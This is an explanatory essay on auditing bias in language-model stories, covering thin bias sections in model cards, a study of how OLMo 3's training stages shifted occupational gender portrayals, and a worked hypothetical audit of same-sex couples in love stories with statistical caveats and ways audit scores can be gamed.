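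The bias sections of these cards are short. OpenAI's sections for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 contain only the test with users' names, which a model can pass even if it writes about a bride and groom for every user. A card that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists three tests under bias and integrity: political even-handedness, election integrity and the question-answering benchmark BBQ. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes even-handedness as treating opposing political viewpoints with equal depth and quality, so testing for it does not measure how a model portrays a group of people.

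None of these bias tests counts what kinds of people a model writes about when the prompt doesn't specify. The companies may count this privately, but readers of the cards can't tell whether a newer model writes about same-sex couples more or less often than the one before it.

### A real audit of gender at each stage

Outsiders can do these counts when a developer releases the model from every stage of training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, testing the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Each version wrote short narratives about people in 15 occupations. Half of the 19,200 narratives came from prompts that stated the person's gender, and half from prompts that left it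 unspecified.

When the model chose a character's gender, tuning made it more likely to write about a woman. Compared with the base model, the odds were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Carpenters and mechanics still remained overwhelmingly male, because multiplying the odds adds little to a very small share. If half of the authors a model writes about are women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 raises their share to 76%, but if only 1% of its carpenters are women, it raises their share to about 3%.

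The comparison with the base model is weakened by a difference in prompts. The base model received a first-person description and the opening of a narrative to continue, while the tuned versions received an instruction to write about the person. The biggest change, between the base model and supervised fine-tuning, therefore coincides with a change of prompt. The later versions shared a prompt, but their results are less distinct, with overlapping 95% intervals of 1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62. Giving the tuned versions the base model's prompt as well would show how much the wording matters.

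This problem affects the results for stated gender less, because men and women had the same prompt at each stage. In the base model, narratives about women were slightly more varied in meaning than those about men. Tuning increased the variety for men by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For women, the increase was 0.27 after supervised fine-tuning and indistinguishable from zero at later stages, so narratives about men became the more varied ones. Someone who tested only the finished model would have found less variety for women without knowing that tuning had produced the gap.

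Gadhia and colleagues also looked for a cause in the supervised examples. Words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were about men, so simple counts don't explain the shift. The search may have been too narrow, because supervised training for this version started from the Think model, which had already been tuned.

The audit had one worker per narrative, so it doesn't show how tuning affects narratives about couples. It also did not separate safety examples from the other tuning examples. But the design would work for both questions.

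### An invented audit of couples

Suppose an auditor has two versions of a model, one from before a tuning step and one from after, and each writes 1,000 love stories from the same prompts. A toxicity classifier flags 40 stories from the first version and 5 from the second. The number of stories with a same-sex couple falls from 100 to 30.

The share of stories flagged as toxic falls from 4% to 0.5%, a drop of 3.5 percentage points (95% interval 2.2 to 4.8). That is good evidence that the classifier flags fewer stories after tuning, but some of the improvement could be false. If the classifier wrongly flags one in ten harmless stories about same-sex couples, it raises about ten false alarms before tuning and three after. A fifth of the apparent improvement would then come from the model writing fewer stories about same-sex couples.

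The share of same-sex couples falls from 10% to 3%. For two independent sets of *n* stories with shares *p₁* and *p₂*, the 95% interval for the drop is roughly

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

This gives a drop of 7.0 ± 2.1 points, which is very unlikely to be due to sampling chance. Removing abuse can't explain the whole drop either. Even if all 40 toxic stories had been about same-sex couples, removing them would have left 60 stories about such couples, and only 30 remain.

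Whether the result counts as erasure depends on the alternative:

| Alternative | Share gap before tuning | Share gap after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Population estimate of 3.5% | +6.5 points | −0.5 points |
| Population estimate of 5% | +5.0 points | −2.0 points |
| The base model's own 10% | 0 | −7.0 points |
| Half of all stories | −40.0 points | −47.0 points |

Someone who wants stories to match a population in which 3.5% of couples are same-sex would conclude that tuning had corrected an excess, because a gap of half a point is well within the margin of error, while someone who chose 5% would find a shortfall. Comparing the tuned model with the base model shows what tuning changed, but the base model's share isn't necessarily the right target. It could be high because the training text included a lot of pornography, for example.

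An auditor who chooses the alternative default after seeing the results can reach almost any verdict. Publishing the choice beforehand prevents this, even if people still disagree about which default is best.

Entropy across the two kinds of couple falls from 0.47 to 0.19 bits. With only two categories, entropy follows directly from the share, so this fall adds no evidence beyond the seven-point drop in the share.

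Entropy is more useful within the stories about same-sex couples. Suppose the 100 stories from before tuning divide evenly among four plots: a first date, a wedding, a family illness and coming out. Their entropy is 2 bits. If 24 of the 30 later stories are about coming out and each other plot has two, the entropy is about 1.04 bits, equivalent to roughly two equally common plots. In that case the couples have become rarer and their stories narrower. (Small samples tend to give entropies that are too low, so the fairest comparison would draw 30 stories at random from the original 100.)

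### Finding the cause

The audit so far shows that the tuning step reduced the number of same-sex couples, but not that the safety examples caused the reduction. To test that, the developer could repeat the step with those examples replaced by an equal amount of other data, as in the test suggested for OLMo.

If that third version wrote 90 stories with same-sex couples, the safety examples would account for most of the drop. If it wrote 35, the rest of the tuning would account for most of it, and the difference between 35 and 30 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Results can also vary between training runs, which the interval above doesn't cover, so the developer should train each version several times.

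Repeated training is expensive, and most outsiders can't do it for a large model. If developers released the model after every training stage, along with the data for that stage, outsiders could at least identify the stage where a change occurs and examine the data used in it. A developer that won't release its base model could run the same audit itself and publish the counts.

### Errors in counting

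Some responses will be refusals, and others will leave a partner's gender unclear. Suppose 100 of the tuned model's 1,000 stories are about couples such as Alex and Jordan, with no pronouns. The same-sex share would still be 3% if all these couples were straight, but it would be 13% if they were all same-sex, and there would be no drop. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor should report refusals and ambiguous stories separately. Leaving them out, as Gadhia and colleagues did with narratives that had no clear gender, can hide a change in how often a model refuses or leaves gender unclear.

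The program that labels the couples also needs to be very accurate. Gadhia and colleagues tested theirs on narratives with a stated gender, and it gave the right gender for 90.5% and the opposite gender for 5.5%. Some of that 5.5% may be mistakes by the model that wrote the narratives, because a model can ignore the gender in its instructions. That accuracy is tolerable when women and men are both common. But if a program mislabelled each partner that often, it would count about one straight couple in ten as same-sex, which would make it impossible to measure a true share of 3%.

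Counting pronouns won't solve this, because about 16% of Gadhia and colleagues' narratives were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. In a story about two women, a program may also have trouble matching each "she" to the right woman. The auditor should check the labels by hand, using many stories about queer couples from each stage of training, because a random sample of 200 stories would contain only about six if their true share were 3%.

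An audit should also vary its prompts, using both templates and realistic requests and reporting the results for each separately. Templates such as "Write a love story about two people" are easy to control, but real requests vary more, from an anniversary poem for a hotel's website to a scene for a detective novel. In the nurse stories, adding "At the altar" could change the result.

Stories from the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent stories. If the 1,000 stories came from ten prompts, even a slight resemblance (a correlation of 0.02 between stories from the same prompt) could widen the interval for the drop to about 3.3 to 10.7 points. Using more prompts with fewer stories each would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as small as 3% to 2%, an audit would need about 3,800 independent stories at each stage.

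### Passing an audit without improving

Once developers know how an auditor will score a model, they can improve the score without fixing the problem. The easiest way to raise the share of same-sex couples is to have the model add token characters. A story about Emma and Jack could mention that Tom and his husband wave from next door, and a program that looks for any same-sex couple would count it. The auditor can prevent this by counting only the central couple, or by measuring how much of the story is about each couple.

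Other measures can also be gamed. A model can lower its toxicity score by avoiding words such as "gay", and raise its regard score by making every gay character cheerful, which would erase any experience of discrimination. It can lower its refusal rate by giving vague answers instead. It can raise a crude variety score by changing the names and towns in the same coming-out story. A developer who chooses the raters or the stories they read can manipulate even human judgement.

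An audit is harder to game if it uses several measures, because a trick that improves one may worsen another. Keeping some prompts secret also helps, since the developer can't train the model on them. OpenAI built some of its tests of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour only after training had finished, and an auditor could write story prompts at the same stage.

Even when nobody is trying to cheat, the numbers can improve without the portrayals improving. For *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B for biographies and personas of people in 63 occupations without stating a gender. On average, the models wrote about women more often than men, and more often than US employment figures would suggest. The main exceptions were manual jobs such as plumber and carpenter. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* reports a similar pattern in ten models,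 with women typically making up 65% to over 80% of characters. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) also found women modestly over-represented, but men over-represented among truck drivers and construction workers.

These results are the reverse of those for the animal stories, in which female characters almost disappeared. An audit of one kind of story can't establish a model's default for another.

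To compare portrayals, Mickel and colleagues also generated texts with the gender stated. They identified the words that distinguished women from men in each set, then measured how close each word in the first set was in meaning to its nearest match in the second. If S is the set of words typical of one gender when the model chose, and W and M are the words typical of women and men when the prompt stated the gender, the score is

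score(S) = average distance from S to W − average distance from S to M

A negative score means that the words are closer to those for women. Words about women scored closer to W and words about men closer to M, so the same differences appear whether the user states a gender or the model assigns one. Women's texts had more words about empathy, care, appearance and yoga, while men's had more about most other sports. Contrary to stereotype, words about family were more typical of men.

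On average, these differences were stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5. If a model writes about more women but describes them in the same limited way, readers will meet the stereotype more often. Comparing two releases can't show whether a deliberate correction caused either change. The score also doesn't establish harm, because it measures only difference. Mickel and colleagues count words about resilience and excellence as harmful because they can make overcoming discrimination seem like an individual's responsibility, but a reader might see them as compliments.

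Non-binary people did not appear in the texts from GPT-3.5 and Llama, and were absent from GPT-4o mini's texts for 35 of the 63 occupations. Mickel and colleagues could not analyse how the models described non-binary people, because the method needed at least 100 texts per group and they set a minimum share of 10%. An audit of couples would face the same difficulty. If 3% of a model's love stories were about same-sex couples, an auditor would need about 3,300 stories to collect 100 about them, and if the model never wrote about same-sex couples, there would be nothing to analyse.
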